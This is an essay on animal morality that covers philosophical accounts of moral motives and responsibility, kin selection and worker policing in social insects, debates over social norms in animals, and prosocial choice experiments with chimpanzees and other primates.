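He argues that the ability to scrutinise our motives doesn't explain how we control them. Suppose a woman notices that she is angry with her son and decides that she shouldn't shout. If the decision simply has a stronger effect on her than the anger does, she has no more control than before. If she has control because she can scrutinise the decision too, we must explain what gives her control over that second act of scrutiny, and the same question arises at every further level.

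A Kantian could reply that control doesn't need an overseer at every level. A driver who brakes at a red light is in control of the car even though she doesn't supervise her own braking. This reply may stop the regress, but it also supports Rowlands's view. If control only requires motives to respond properly to the situation, some animals may have some control, since chimpanzees can hold back an impulse and foresee many of the effects of their actions.

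The regress shows at most that scrutiny does not explain control, so Rowlands still has to show that an unreflective creature can act for moral reasons. He imagines a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels compassion when others suffer and acts to relieve them, but he can't ask whether his feelings are the right ones to have. Rowlands thinks Myshkin acts for moral reasons even though nobody should praise or blame him, which makes him a moral subject but not a moral agent. He also discusses the two ten-year-olds who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. Their age reduces their responsibility, but they admitted planning to kill a child, and Rowlands concludes that their motives were still evil.

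Both cases make it plausible that having a moral motive is different from being responsible. They are less helpful about animals, because it is hard to picture Myshkin without an ordinary human understanding of what suffering is and who is suffering. Rowlands therefore needs an account of moral motives that does not depend on that understanding.

He argues that an emotion can be about something moral because of what it reliably responds to, whatever the creature thinks about it. If an animal regularly feels distress at a companion's distress, and the feeling regularly moves it to help, its emotion tracks the fact that the companion's distress is bad. The animal can act for that reason without thinking "this creature's distress is bad."

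### Whether tracking distress amounts to concern

Suppose a hotel guest can't sleep because a baby is crying in the next room. The crying upsets him, so every night he goes next door and rocks the baby until it stops. The baby's distress reliably causes his own, which reliably moves him to help, but he helps so that he can sleep.

Rowlands could answer that the guest's annoyance is a response to noise in general, since a drill would have annoyed him as much. To meet this objection, suppose that only crying upsets the guest, and that he finds it harrowing and not just irritating. If he would be equally content with earplugs, he still isn't concerned for the baby. So an animal could meet Rowlands's conditions without moral concern, although it would be sensitive to something that matters morally.

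Simoneau-Gilbert gives emotional contagion a larger role. She argues that an empathetic animal's feeling is directed at another individual who is suffering. On her account, by suffering along with that individual, the animal gains access to the fact that the other's suffering is bad. If it can also recognise when one animal hurts another on purpose, it has access to what makes that wrong. The first claim matters most, because a feeling about the other animal is already more than the guest's discomfort. But catching another's distress doesn't guarantee that the feeling is about the other animal.

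The biologist Alex Kacelnik wants proof that an animal understands another's feelings and has the goal of improving the other's well-being. Monsó and Andrews think requiring understanding is too strict, since an animal may need only to read the other's behaviour. This seems right, because a person can want a baby to feel better without knowing what is wrong with it. The animal must still have something like the goal of improving the other's well-being, but it can have other goals too. As Monsó and Andrews point out, someone who frees a prisoner partly for company may also think that the prisoner should be free.

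### A sense of what is appropriate

Andrews separately proposes an account of norms that she calls naive normativity. It requires an animal to identify agents, tell members of its group from outsiders, learn its group's traditions from others, and be sensitive to whether behaviour is appropriate by the standard of those traditions. She thinks there is good evidence that many animals meet the first three conditions. To meet the fourth, an animal need only tend to feel bad when others break with the group's ways or good when they follow them, without having an explicit rule in mind.

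The fourth condition is the hardest to test, because an animal may dislike unfamiliar behaviour simply because it is unfamiliar. An animal that met all four conditions might still have no concern for anyone. The traditions could be about how to greet or what to eat, or they could be cruel. A schoolboy who sneers at a new pupil for wearing the wrong socks, for example, has a strong sense of what is appropriate. Conversely, Myshkin could help people in distress without any sense that a rule required it. Evidence that a species has social norms, the patterns of conduct that groups maintain by rewarding or penalising their members, is therefore distinct from evidence that its members care about one another.

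### Good and ill will

Rowlands limits moral responsibility to reflective agents, but several philosophers now think he concedes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a wild chimpanzee called Duane, a former alpha male who used to lead females away from the group to dominate them for sex. When a female called Lola did not do what he wanted, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. Rowlands's distinction implies that Duane had bad motives but nobody should blame him.

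His critics start from P. F. Strawson's account of responsibility, in which people feel gratitude or resentment in response to the quality of another's will, meaning the goodwill, malice or indifference that an action shows. A woman who helps a friend just to make his day easier shows goodwill, even if she never thinks about duty. If people can show good or ill will without moral concepts, perhaps animals can too. An elephant that helps a sick matriarch out of sympathy would then deserve credit, and Duane would deserve resentment for his indifference to Lola's welfare.

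A common but weak objection is that attributing moral capacities to animals would commit us to punishing them, as courts in medieval Europe did. We can judge that a stranger treats his brother badly without having any right to punish him, and punishment makes little sense if the offender can't understand what it is for.

A more serious difficulty is that indifference shows ill will only in a creature that could have cared. A falling rock can't care about the person it hits, so it shows them no ill will. If chimpanzees can feel sympathy and restrain themselves, Duane was not like a rock, but he may still have been unable to do either in the middle of a rage. Resentment also seems to include a demand for better treatment. Lola's companions could perhaps have made that demand in a way Duane would understand, but a human reading about him can't. Simoneau-Gilbert treats moral agency as a matter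 of degree and separates it from responsibility, so an animal can be a moral agent to some extent without being fully answerable for what it does. Her view fits the uncertainty about Duane better than a single threshold would.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Suppose everyone agreed that a certain chimpanzee comforts her friends because she is concerned for them and gets angry when they let her down, but takes no interest in how strangers treat one another and never asks whether her anger is justified. Bekoff and Pierce would call her moral, de Waal would say that she had only the building blocks of morality, and Korsgaard would deny that she had even those. Further observation of the chimpanzee would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what morality requires.

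Fitzpatrick argues that two groups in this debate often talk past each other. He thinks Korsgaard and Rowlands are analysing a concept, guided by their theories of what makes moral claims binding, while de Waal, Bekoff and Pierce are trying to describe a biological phenomenon. Within the second group, he finds few disagreements that evidence could resolve, because the participants could agree on which capacities each species has and still differ over which to call "morality". He compares this to asking whether vervet monkeys' alarm calls are a language, when the answer depends on which sense of "language" is meant and neither sense is the real one. He recommends studying particular capacities and dropping the question of whether they amount to morality.

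This is good advice for people who study animals, but it leaves several disagreements unresolved. One is over whether a creature that cannot reflect can have obligations or act for moral reasons. Korsgaard and Rowlands disagree about where moral claims get their authority, and changing the vocabulary would not settle that. Another is over whether anyone can fairly resent what Duane did.

There are also factual disagreements about which species have which capacities. Fitzpatrick himself notes a dispute over what kind of empathy various animals have and how well they understand other minds. A chimpanzee that embraces the loser of a fight may want the loser to feel better, or may only want to feel better herself. Which motive she has does not depend on which one we call moral.

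## Evolutionary models and insect societies

Biologists can explain why a behaviour evolved without knowing which motive, if any, produces it. Ants, bees and wasps are the standard example, because in many species the workers give up most or all of their own reproduction to raise the queen's young. W. D. Hamilton published the best-known explanation in 1964. On his rule, a tendency to help others spreads by natural selection if

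rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a gene in the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from the same recent ancestor. For human full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene that led a woman to have one fewer child would spread if her sister had more than two extra children as a result.

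The rule does not include what the helper wants or feels. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, likewise use "altruism" only in its biological sense. A woman who helped her sister out of love and one who helped out of fear of her sister would be equally altruistic in this sense if the effects on reproduction were the same.

### Relatedness in a hive

In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set, from their mother. All of a male's sperm therefore carry the same genes, so his daughters share all the genes they inherit from him, which make up half of each daughter's genes. If they also have the same mother, they share on average half of the genes they inherit from her, so their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

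A worker's brother has no father, so he can share only the half of her genes that came from their mother. On average he has half of those, so her relatedness to him is 1/4. Her relatedness to her own son is 1/2, because he gets half of her genes. Workers of many species cannot mate but can still produce sons by laying unfertilised eggs, which develop into males.

A worker that raises equal numbers of full sisters and brothers has an average relatedness to them of 1/2, the same as she would have to her own offspring. The relatedness of 3/4 between full sisters therefore does not mean that these insects are bound to be self-sacrificing.

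### Why workers eat one another's eggs

Similar arithmetic helps to explain why honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Suppose the queen has mated with k males and each has fathered an equal share of the workers. The chance that another worker has the same father is 1/k. If she does, she is a full sister, and her son's relatedness to the first worker is half of 3/4, or 3/8. If not, she is a half-sister with a relatedness of 1/4, and the figure for her son is 1/8. A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore

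(1/k)(3/8) + (1 − 1/k)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4 however many males the queen has mated with.

| Queen's mates (k) | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for a brother. If the queen has one mate, this replaces a male related to the worker by 0.375 with one related by 0.25. With two mates, the two males are equally related to the worker. With ten, about the number for a honeybee queen, the brother is more closely related by 0.1. Relatedness alone therefore favours such policing once the queen has more than two mates. However many mates the queen has, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males, so selection also favours a worker that lays eggs herself while eating everybody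 else's.

Ratnieks's lecture slides, *Male Production*, double all these figures because they use a different scale, but the order is the same. The slides also describe an experiment in which he and Kirk Visscher moved eggs laid by queens and by workers into honeybee colonies. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs, many of which were gone within an hour.

Ratnieks also reports a comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed one another in all seven species studied where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of 34 other species. Workers' sons averaged 0.14 percent of males where workers were closer to the queen's sons, and 14 percent where they were closer to other workers' sons. These results strongly support the arithmetic, but relatedness does not explain why workers police in those seven other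 species. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest other benefits, such as making laying workers do more work, and in some species the workers that police also lay eggs.

### Coercion and willingness

Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers would lay if nobody policed them. A worker that switches from working to laying may gain sons, but the colony loses her labour, and if every worker laid, the colony would die. In a large colony where workers' sons have replaced most of the queen's, the costs and benefits balance when the proportion of workers that lay is

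(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14 percent for a queen with one mate, 33 percent for two and 54 percent for the honeybee, whose workers have a relatedness of only 0.3. In fact, fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand lays while the colony has a queen. Relatedness alone could explain why many workers help, but not why almost none of them lay.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether policing explains the difference, using data on nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured how effective policing was by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. In one set of honeybee trials, for example, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived for a day, against 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs, which makes policing 98.5 percent effective. They counted a worker as laying if dissection showed active ovaries.

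| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
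| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing (correlation −0.94). In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what Hamilton's rule would predict if policing played no part. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (−0.79). Relatedness seems to reduce laying, but differences in policing hide this effect in colonies with a queen.

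The results held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for common ancestry, but ten species is a small sample, and some of the figures don't fit the explanation well. If policing were all that stopped workers from laying, more of them should lay when the queen is gone. The increase is enormous in honeybees and common wasps, but the proportion hardly changes in Norwegian and Saxon wasps, and it falls in the paper wasp. Coercion explains the near-total restraint of honeybees better than the milder restraint of these three wasps.

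The share of larvae that become queens provides a separate test. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if honeybee larvae could control their own development, 56 percent would become queens. Only about 0.01 percent do, because adult workers feed most larvae too little. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers develop in identical closed cells, so adults cannot control their development through feeding. The predicted share for *Melipona* is 20 percent, and up to 20 percent of females do become queens. The colony needs only one or two queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

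Ratnieks and Wenseleers call the altruism of honeybees "enforced" rather than "voluntary". In their sense, altruism is voluntary if selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if selection favours it because of coercion, regardless of what a bee is willing to do. Policing honeybees destroy the egg and need not touch the worker that laid it, so a worker that never lays may never have met any resistance. Over many generations, workers gained little by laying eggs that nestmates would eat, so selection reduced their tendency to lay.

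Some insects use force on one another directly. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers end a nestmate's attempt to overthrow the breeding female by holding the challenger down. But coercion in this sense doesn't require a mind on either side. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also count soybean plants as enforcers, because the plants cut off supplies to root nodules whose bacteria fail to fix nitrogen.

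### Whether insects have social norms

Powell (2023) argues in *Social norms and superorganisms* that the best case for social norms outside our own species is in social insects, not apes. She defines norms by their function, as social arrangements that regulate behaviour so as to resolve conflicts between individuals and their group in the group's favour. She thinks insects can have such norms without the psychology that supports human ones, just as octopuses have eyes that evolved separately from ours.

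Powell thinks a norm requires enforcement by the community, or by members with that special task. Enforcers must also act regardless of their own interests, their rank or their kinship with the offender. A chimpanzee that hits whoever takes her own food doesn't meet this standard. Nor do lions, which share a territory and hunt together but do nothing to pride members that hang back while others take the risks. A chimpanzee that moves to a new group may adopt the local way of cracking nuts, but Powell knows of no evidence that the others would mind if she didn't.

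Insects do better on this test. Besides egg-laying and the rearing of queens, Powell cites the policing of rank in some queenless ant colonies. If an ant makes a false display of dominance, a nestmate may spray her with a secretion that marks her as an offender, and low-ranking workers then attack her together.

The test fits some policing insects better than others. Workers do all the policing in honeybees, hornets, common wasps and German wasps. In the other six species that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared, the queen does some or all of it, which can look more like a dominant animal suppressing her rivals. Powell can reply that she bases her argument on the most advanced insect societies.

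Powell is less convincing when she calls relatedness a "nonfactor" in the evolution of insect altruism and policing. She points out that many queens mate with several males, many colonies have several queens, and termites police one another although both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. Termites do show that policing doesn't require the unusual genetics of bees. But in the comparison of 109 species, relatedness predicted both who policed and whose sons survived. Powell may be right that policing workers don't spare the eggs of their closer relatives, but relatedness could still help explain why policing evolved.

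Some critics would say that "punishment" and "policing" are only metaphors here, because insects feel no indignation or shame and have no idea that they are enforcing a rule. Powell accepts that insects probably have no conception of their norms, and offers "functional social norms" as a possible compromise. With that label her claim is defensible, but it is about how colonies work, not whether any bee has a moral psychology. She also accepts the odd consequence that species whose workers have completely lost their ovaries need no norm against workers laying eggs, because there is no conflict over it left to resolve.

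Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and others propose a wider definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they identify social norms with socially maintained patterns of conformity in a community. A pattern counts if members keep to it because of how others respond to what they do. The response could be an attack or a reward, such as acceptance or higher status. The definition excludes sheltering from the rain, which people do because of the weather, not because of how others respond. It also lets researchers look for norms without first settling what goes on in an animal's head, although Andrews claims in *The week of animal social norms!* that animals have the right kinds of minds for them.

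Mormon crickets seem to show that this definition is too broad. They march in swarms and eat swarm-mates that fail to march, so the behaviour of the others keeps each cricket marching. It sounds absurd to say that crickets have a norm of marching, but Westra and his colleagues accept that the definition implies this. They say that some norms may arise from very simple dispositions, while others, such as the norms of human language, depend on a much richer psychology. On their view, a community can have a norm even if none of its members represents a rule.

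This reply is consistent, but it leaves out an important difference. If muggers attack anyone who walks home through the park, people will go round by the road. The muggers maintain this pattern, but there is no norm against walking through the park, and the muggers would not want everybody to stay away. The crickets seem more like the muggers than like neighbours who disapprove of a short cut, since a cricket can presumably eat a straggler just because it is food. One possible repair is to require that the response exist at least partly because it discourages deviation. Honeybee policing might meet this requirement, since suppressing workers' reproduction is probably part of why it evolved, but the crickets' eating of stragglers probably would not.

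Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024), in *Are Ants not only ‘Social Insects’, but also ‘Nomic Insects’?*, ask the more demanding question of whether ants show signs of being "nomic", meaning able to act in the light of rules. One suggestion is that ants follow traffic rules when several columns are going to and from the nest. But orderly traffic could arise if each ant just turned away from collisions, and then the ants would conform to a rule without following one. It would help to know how ants treat a nestmate that goes the wrong way. If they did nothing, the traffic pattern would not be a norm even on Westra's definition. If they pushed her back into line, it might be one, but that still wouldn't show that any ant was guided by the rule.

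### What insects may want or feel

Insects have preferences in the economist's sense that they choose some things over others. It is uncertain whether they want anything in a richer sense. Powell cites reviews of research on insect minds suggesting that social insects are more flexible than people used to think. They can learn to pull a string for a reward, and they can learn the concept of "same" or "different" using one sense and apply it using another. They also have emotion-like states, such as negative arousal, that affect their decisions.

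"Emotion-like" is a cautious term because it does not imply that the animal feels anything. A bee that became slower to try unfamiliar flowers after a spider attacked her would be in an emotion-like state if the attack had changed how she weighed risks in general. We could not tell from her choices alone whether she also felt something like fear. Even if she did, the fear would be about her own danger and would not show that she noticed what other bees felt or wanted.

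### What a fitness model leaves out

Hamilton's rule has no term for what the recipient wants. The benefit, b, is a number of offspring, and an insect can raise that number by frustrating another's preferences. If a worker honeybee's tendency to lay eggs counts as a preference, her nestmates thwart it by eating her eggs. Real honeybees, like Darwin's imaginary hive-bees, give us reason not to infer kindness from cooperation, since nothing in the evidence on this policing suggests that a worker gives any weight to what another wants.

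But the rule cannot show that apparent concern is really selfish, either, because the reason a motive evolved is different from what the motive is about. Parental care spreads because it leaves more surviving children, but it doesn't follow that a mother who sits up with a sick child is really looking after her genes. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but a couple using contraception can want sex without wanting a child.

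Fitness models can help predict which dispositions are likely to last. A tendency to make sacrifices for unrelated animals would normally die out if it never benefited the helper or its relatives. So if chimpanzees do care about unrelated companions, that concern has probably benefited them or their relatives in some way, or is a by-product of something that did. Policing an egg is much the same task every time, and a fixed response to chemical cues may be enough for it. A companion can get into many kinds of trouble, so helping it may require a more flexible response, such as attention to what it is trying to do. Selection could have produced that attention along with either concern for the companion or a strong dislike of its screams, and the values of r, b and c could be the same in both cases.

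## Choice experiments on giving others food and what they want

Researchers use prosocial choice tests to study whether an animal cares what its companions get. The animal chooses between food for itself alone and the same food for itself plus food for a partner, so it can feed the partner without giving up any of its own food. The options are written as 1/0 and 1/1, with the chooser's share first. If the animal values the partner's share even slightly, it should pick 1/1.

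Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, ran the test at two sites. In Louisiana, two chimpanzees faced each other from opposite enclosures, with a two-armed device between them. Each arm carried two food trays. When the chooser pulled an arm's handle, one tray slid towards the chooser and the other towards the partner. One arm had food on both trays, and the other only on the chooser's. In Texas, the two animals sat side by side, separated by wire mesh, facing two shelves, one above the other. The chooser pulled a hose that swept the food on one shelf within reach, and the other shelf then locked.

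As a control, the researchers also offered each chooser the same options when the other enclosure was empty, because an animal may prefer 1/1 for reasons unrelated to a partner. It may favour one side of the apparatus or go wherever it sees more food. Only a difference between the two conditions is evidence of interest in the partner. Some experimenters use a stricter control, in which the partner is present but cannot reach the food, because company alone can make an animal more active.

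The seven chimpanzees in Louisiana made 36 choices in each condition. They chose 1/1 in 58 percent of trials with a partner and 56 percent alone. The eleven in Texas, who had up to 80 choices in each condition, chose it 48 percent of the time in both. None of the 18 chose it significantly more often when a companion was there to eat the food. Position had a much larger effect. In Louisiana, the odds of choosing 1/1 nearly doubled when it was on the right.

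*What's in it for me?* (Jensen, Hare and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar result with chimpanzees that pulled ropes to get food. In some trials, the chooser got nothing either way and could only decide whether food went to the other side. According to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves*, the chimpanzees showed neither altruism nor spite, making no special effort to feed a partner or deprive it of food.

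The chimpanzees may have been too intent on their own food to think about anyone else's. Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities*, tried to rule this out by separating getting food from giving it. In Louisiana, the chooser used a stick to knock one piece of fruit down a ramp towards itself, and could then knock another down a second ramp towards the partner. It had two minutes, so it could eat first. The same seven chimpanzees sent the second piece across in 64 percent of trials with a partner and 70 percent with nobody there. In Texas, where eleven chimpanzees used the two shelves, the figures were 48 and 43 percent. One of the eleven, Coco, gave significantly more often when she had a partner, but she showed no such preference when she later took part in the experiment by Silk and colleagues.

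### Tokens and touch-screens

The first clearly positive result came from an experiment that used no machinery. In *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, Horner, Carter and colleagues (2011) tested seven females with three partners each. The chooser took tokens from a bucket that held 15 of each of two colours, and handed them to an experimenter. One colour brought a packet of food for her alone, and the other brought a packet for each of them. The New York Times (2011) reported that all seven favoured the colour that brought food for both, at rates of up to 66.7 percent. The chimpanzees had no preference between the colours in the control sessions.

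Mendonça, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found a much stronger preference. They tested three mothers and their offspring, with each pair together in one compartment. The chooser touched one of three shapes on a screen. Each shape released a piece of apple to the chooser, to its partner or to both. Over 144 trials each, the six animals chose food for both 79 percent of the time on average. Five chose it far more often than expected by chance, while Pan, one of the mothers, chose food for herself alone in 70 percent of trials.

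| Study | Chimpanzees | Food sent to other side, partner present | Food sent to other side, partner absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk and colleagues, Louisiana | 7 | 58% | 56% |
| Silk and colleagues, Texas | 11 | 48% | 48% |
| Vonk and colleagues, Louisiana | 7 | 64% | 70% |
| Vonk and colleagues, Texas | 11 | 48% | 43% |
| Horner and colleagues | 7 | about 60% | no preference |
| Mendonça and colleagues | 6 | 79% (of three options) | not tested |

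Silk's result and Horner's differ less than they appear to. If a chimpanzee chooses the generous token 60 percent of the time with a partner and 50 percent without one, the partner's presence multiplies the odds of that choice by 1.5. Silk and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.1 at both sites, but their 95 percent range runs up to 1.59 in Louisiana and 1.43 in Texas. The Louisiana data are therefore compatible with an effect as large as Horner's, and the Texas data only narrowly exclude it. Silk and colleagues had good evidence against a strong tendency to feed companions, but weaker evidence against a slight one.

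Horner's result also has problems. Michael Tomasello told The New York Times that it was "uninterpretable", because the control sessions came after the test sessions and the chimpanzees might by then have tired of the colour they had been choosing. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suggest that the chimpanzees may have liked the sound of an experimenter unwrapping food, which they heard more of when they chose the generous token because it produced two packets. The control sessions don't rule this out, because in them both colours produced food only for the chooser.

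The touch-screen result is harder to interpret because there was no control without a partner. Before the experiment, each chimpanzee spent 200 trials alone with both feeders, learning which sounds went with which deliveries. During this training, the sound for "food for both" meant two pieces for the chimpanzee. Choosers may have kept preferring that sound after a partner took over the second feeder, although the researchers never saw one try to steal the partner's apple. Yamamoto and Tanaka (2010) did include a partner-absent control in an earlier chimpanzee experiment with buttons, reported in *The influence of kin relationship and reciprocal context*. They found no prosocial tendency, even within the three mother–offspring pairs they tested.

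More surprisingly, Cleo, one of the touch-screen daughters, gave apple to her mother in 68 percent of 96 trials when her only other option was to take it herself. If she chose by a weighted sum, she must have given her mother's apple more weight than her own. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that she may have been afraid of her mother, since the two sat about 40 centimetres apart. They also doubt how well Cleo understood the symbols, because she had chosen food for both in every trial of the first experiment and so had never seen what the other symbols did.

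### Why the results disagree

Frans de Waal, who worked on the token study, thought that chimpanzees in the earlier experiments did not understand the apparatus. He said in Scientific American's *On the Origin of Cooperative Species* that they had to work out a complex food delivery system and often sat too far from their partners to see how their actions helped them. Silk and colleagues had included trials in Texas in which one option fed only the chooser and the other fed only the other side. The choosers picked their own food more than 90 percent of the time, which shows that they were paying attention and understood what they would get themselves, but not that they understood what the other side would get.

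Vonk and colleagues have better evidence that their animals understood the task. The Louisiana chimpanzees knocked down their own fruit after about 4.5 seconds on average but took about a minute to knock down the other piece, so they evidently knew which one they could eat. Each had also been in the recipient's position 24 times. But a chimpanzee could know that a piece of fruit is out of reach without thinking about who will get it.

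To check that the chooser understands the task, an experimenter can let it walk round to the partner's side and eat what arrives there. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, were surprised at how many studies include no test of understanding. But too much training is also a problem, because an animal that has often eaten from the partner's tray may keep sending food there out of habit. Tokens make the task harder because the animal must remember what each one can be exchanged for, as *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* explains.

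The sight of food can also produce choices that look generous. House, Silk and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees chose 1/1 over 1/0 very slightly more often than not. When the researchers added an unreachable piece of food to the 1/0 side, so that both sides had the same amount, the preference disappeared. This suggests that the chimpanzees had been drawn to the larger amount of food.

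Other researchers think food has the opposite effect, because chimpanzees compete for it and may stop paying attention to others when they see it. The evidence is mixed. According to Tennie and colleagues, the one study that directly compared delivering food with delivering other objects found that chimpanzees helped equally often with both. But *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys made prosocial choices only when their own reward was delayed.

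In the same experiment, five-year-old children did not make prosocial choices, and seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds don't care about anybody. A child may be thinking about her own sweet, or may not see why it matters which handle she pulls. If this test can miss concern in children who can talk, a negative result from a chimpanzee is weak evidence that it lacks concern for others.

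### Pegs and begging

A helpful act may also come from curiosity. In stimulus enhancement, an animal becomes interested in an object because another animal is doing something with it. If a chimpanzee rattles a box that it cannot open, its neighbour may start playing with a peg attached to the box and happen to open it. An experimenter who counted only released pegs would record this as help.

Tennie and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees want to help a companion get food. At a sanctuary in Uganda, 13 chimpanzees could each release a peg connected to a food box across a corridor, where a companion was shaking it with a chain. Releasing the peg unlocked the box for six of the chimpanzees and locked a working box for the other seven. If the chimpanzees wanted to help, the first group should have released the peg more often.

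The two groups released the peg at similar rates at first, 83 percent of the time in the first group and 86 percent in the second, and both lost interest over 16 trials. When the researchers then gave the choosers access to the food, the second group still released the peg in 61 percent of trials, even though this spoiled their own chance of eating. They evidently hadn't learned what the peg did by watching. The first part of the experiment therefore shows how easily curiosity can be mistaken for help. It isn't evidence that the animals were indifferent to others, because they couldn't have been trying to help or hinder anyone with a peg whose effect they didn't know.

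In the second part, the researchers taught the chimpanzees how the boxes worked. When the chimpanzees could get the food themselves, the first group released the peg 96 percent of the time and the second group never did. When a companion was there instead, both groups seldom touched the peg, whether the companion could reach the box or was sitting somewhere else. This is good evidence that these chimpanzees, who understood how the peg worked, were not interested in using it to feed their companions.

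But only eleven animals took part in the second experiment, and they released the peg too rarely for the results to explain why chimpanzees at the same sanctuary had released one in an earlier study. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that those chimpanzees released food or objects more often when a companion was there and asking. The asking may have made them want to help, or the commotion may have drawn their attention to the peg. Tennie and colleagues add that chimpanzees might act differently if more were at stake, for instance if releasing the peg freed a companion from confinement.

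The effect of begging varies between experiments. In Louisiana, partners begged in 55 percent of Vonk's trials, but this made no overall difference to how often choosers gave. One chooser, Candy, gave less often when her partner begged. In the token study, choosers were generous to partners that waited quietly or reached for the food, and least generous to partners that begged or pestered them. This result counts against the suggestion that chimpanzees give only to be left in peace. It also fits poorly with the idea that they respect what others want, since a begging partner makes its wishes unusually clear.

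Together, these experiments suggest that chimpanzees have at most a weak tendency to feed companions in the laboratory, and that small changes in the set-up can produce or remove it. They provide little evidence on whether a chimpanzee would help a friend with something other than food.

### Monkeys that feed their groups

Apes don't seem to do better than monkeys in these experiments, which suggests that concern for others doesn't depend on intelligence or on kinship with humans. Judith Burkart and her colleagues let common marmosets, small South American monkeys, choose between pulling a tray that brought food to a partner and one that brought food to nobody. The marmosets got nothing either way but often fed the partner, and fed kin more than others. Marmosets breed cooperatively, with fathers and older siblings carrying the infants and sharing food with them.

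Burkart and her colleagues later tested whole groups, so that no experimenter had to separate animals from their companions. One animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of the rest of the group, but could not get it itself. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues summarise the results for 15 primate species. The best predictor of how readily animals fed the others was how much care infants in that species get from group members other than the mother. Social bonds also had some effect.

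The result makes evolutionary sense, because a readiness to offer food is useful to a species whose members all feed the young. But Tennie and colleagues note that researchers have not consistently replicated the findings on these monkeys, and they suspect that the order of the tests affected some of the results. Cotton-top tamarins, which also breed cooperatively, failed to give food to their long-term mates in one study but favoured them in another. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues recommend testing more species outside the primates, since few primates breed cooperatively and many other animals do.

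Even if the marmosets' generosity is real, it may have little to do with what their companions want. In the experiment with pairs, it made no difference whether the partner reached for the food. In the group tests, marmosets pulled less when another was reaching. Marmosets may just like to provide food, whether or not their companions want it.

High-ranking long-tailed macaques gave more than low-ranking ones, perhaps partly to assert their rank. Jackdaws gave more when their partner approached the food. They may have been responding to what the partner wanted, or the partner's movement may simply have drawn their attention to that side.

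### Helping someone who is after something

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) studied help with a task in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*. An unfamiliar person reached through bars for a stick that was too far away. Chimpanzees handed it over as often as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward, and kept helping when it took more effort. In a third experiment, chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

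*With a Little Help from a Friend*, a commentary on the study, treats it as a strength that the apes had never depended on these people for food or favours. Tennie and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees had often handed objects back to their caregivers, who sometimes rewarded them for it. Occasional rewards produce persistent habits, which might explain why the chimpanzees handed over sticks, but this is a less natural explanation of the third experiment.

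Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put two chimpanzees in neighbouring booths and gave a straw to the one that needed a stick and a stick to the one that needed a straw. The chimpanzees handed over their tools when their partners asked, but each had only one tool to give, so they could give the right one without understanding the partner's task.

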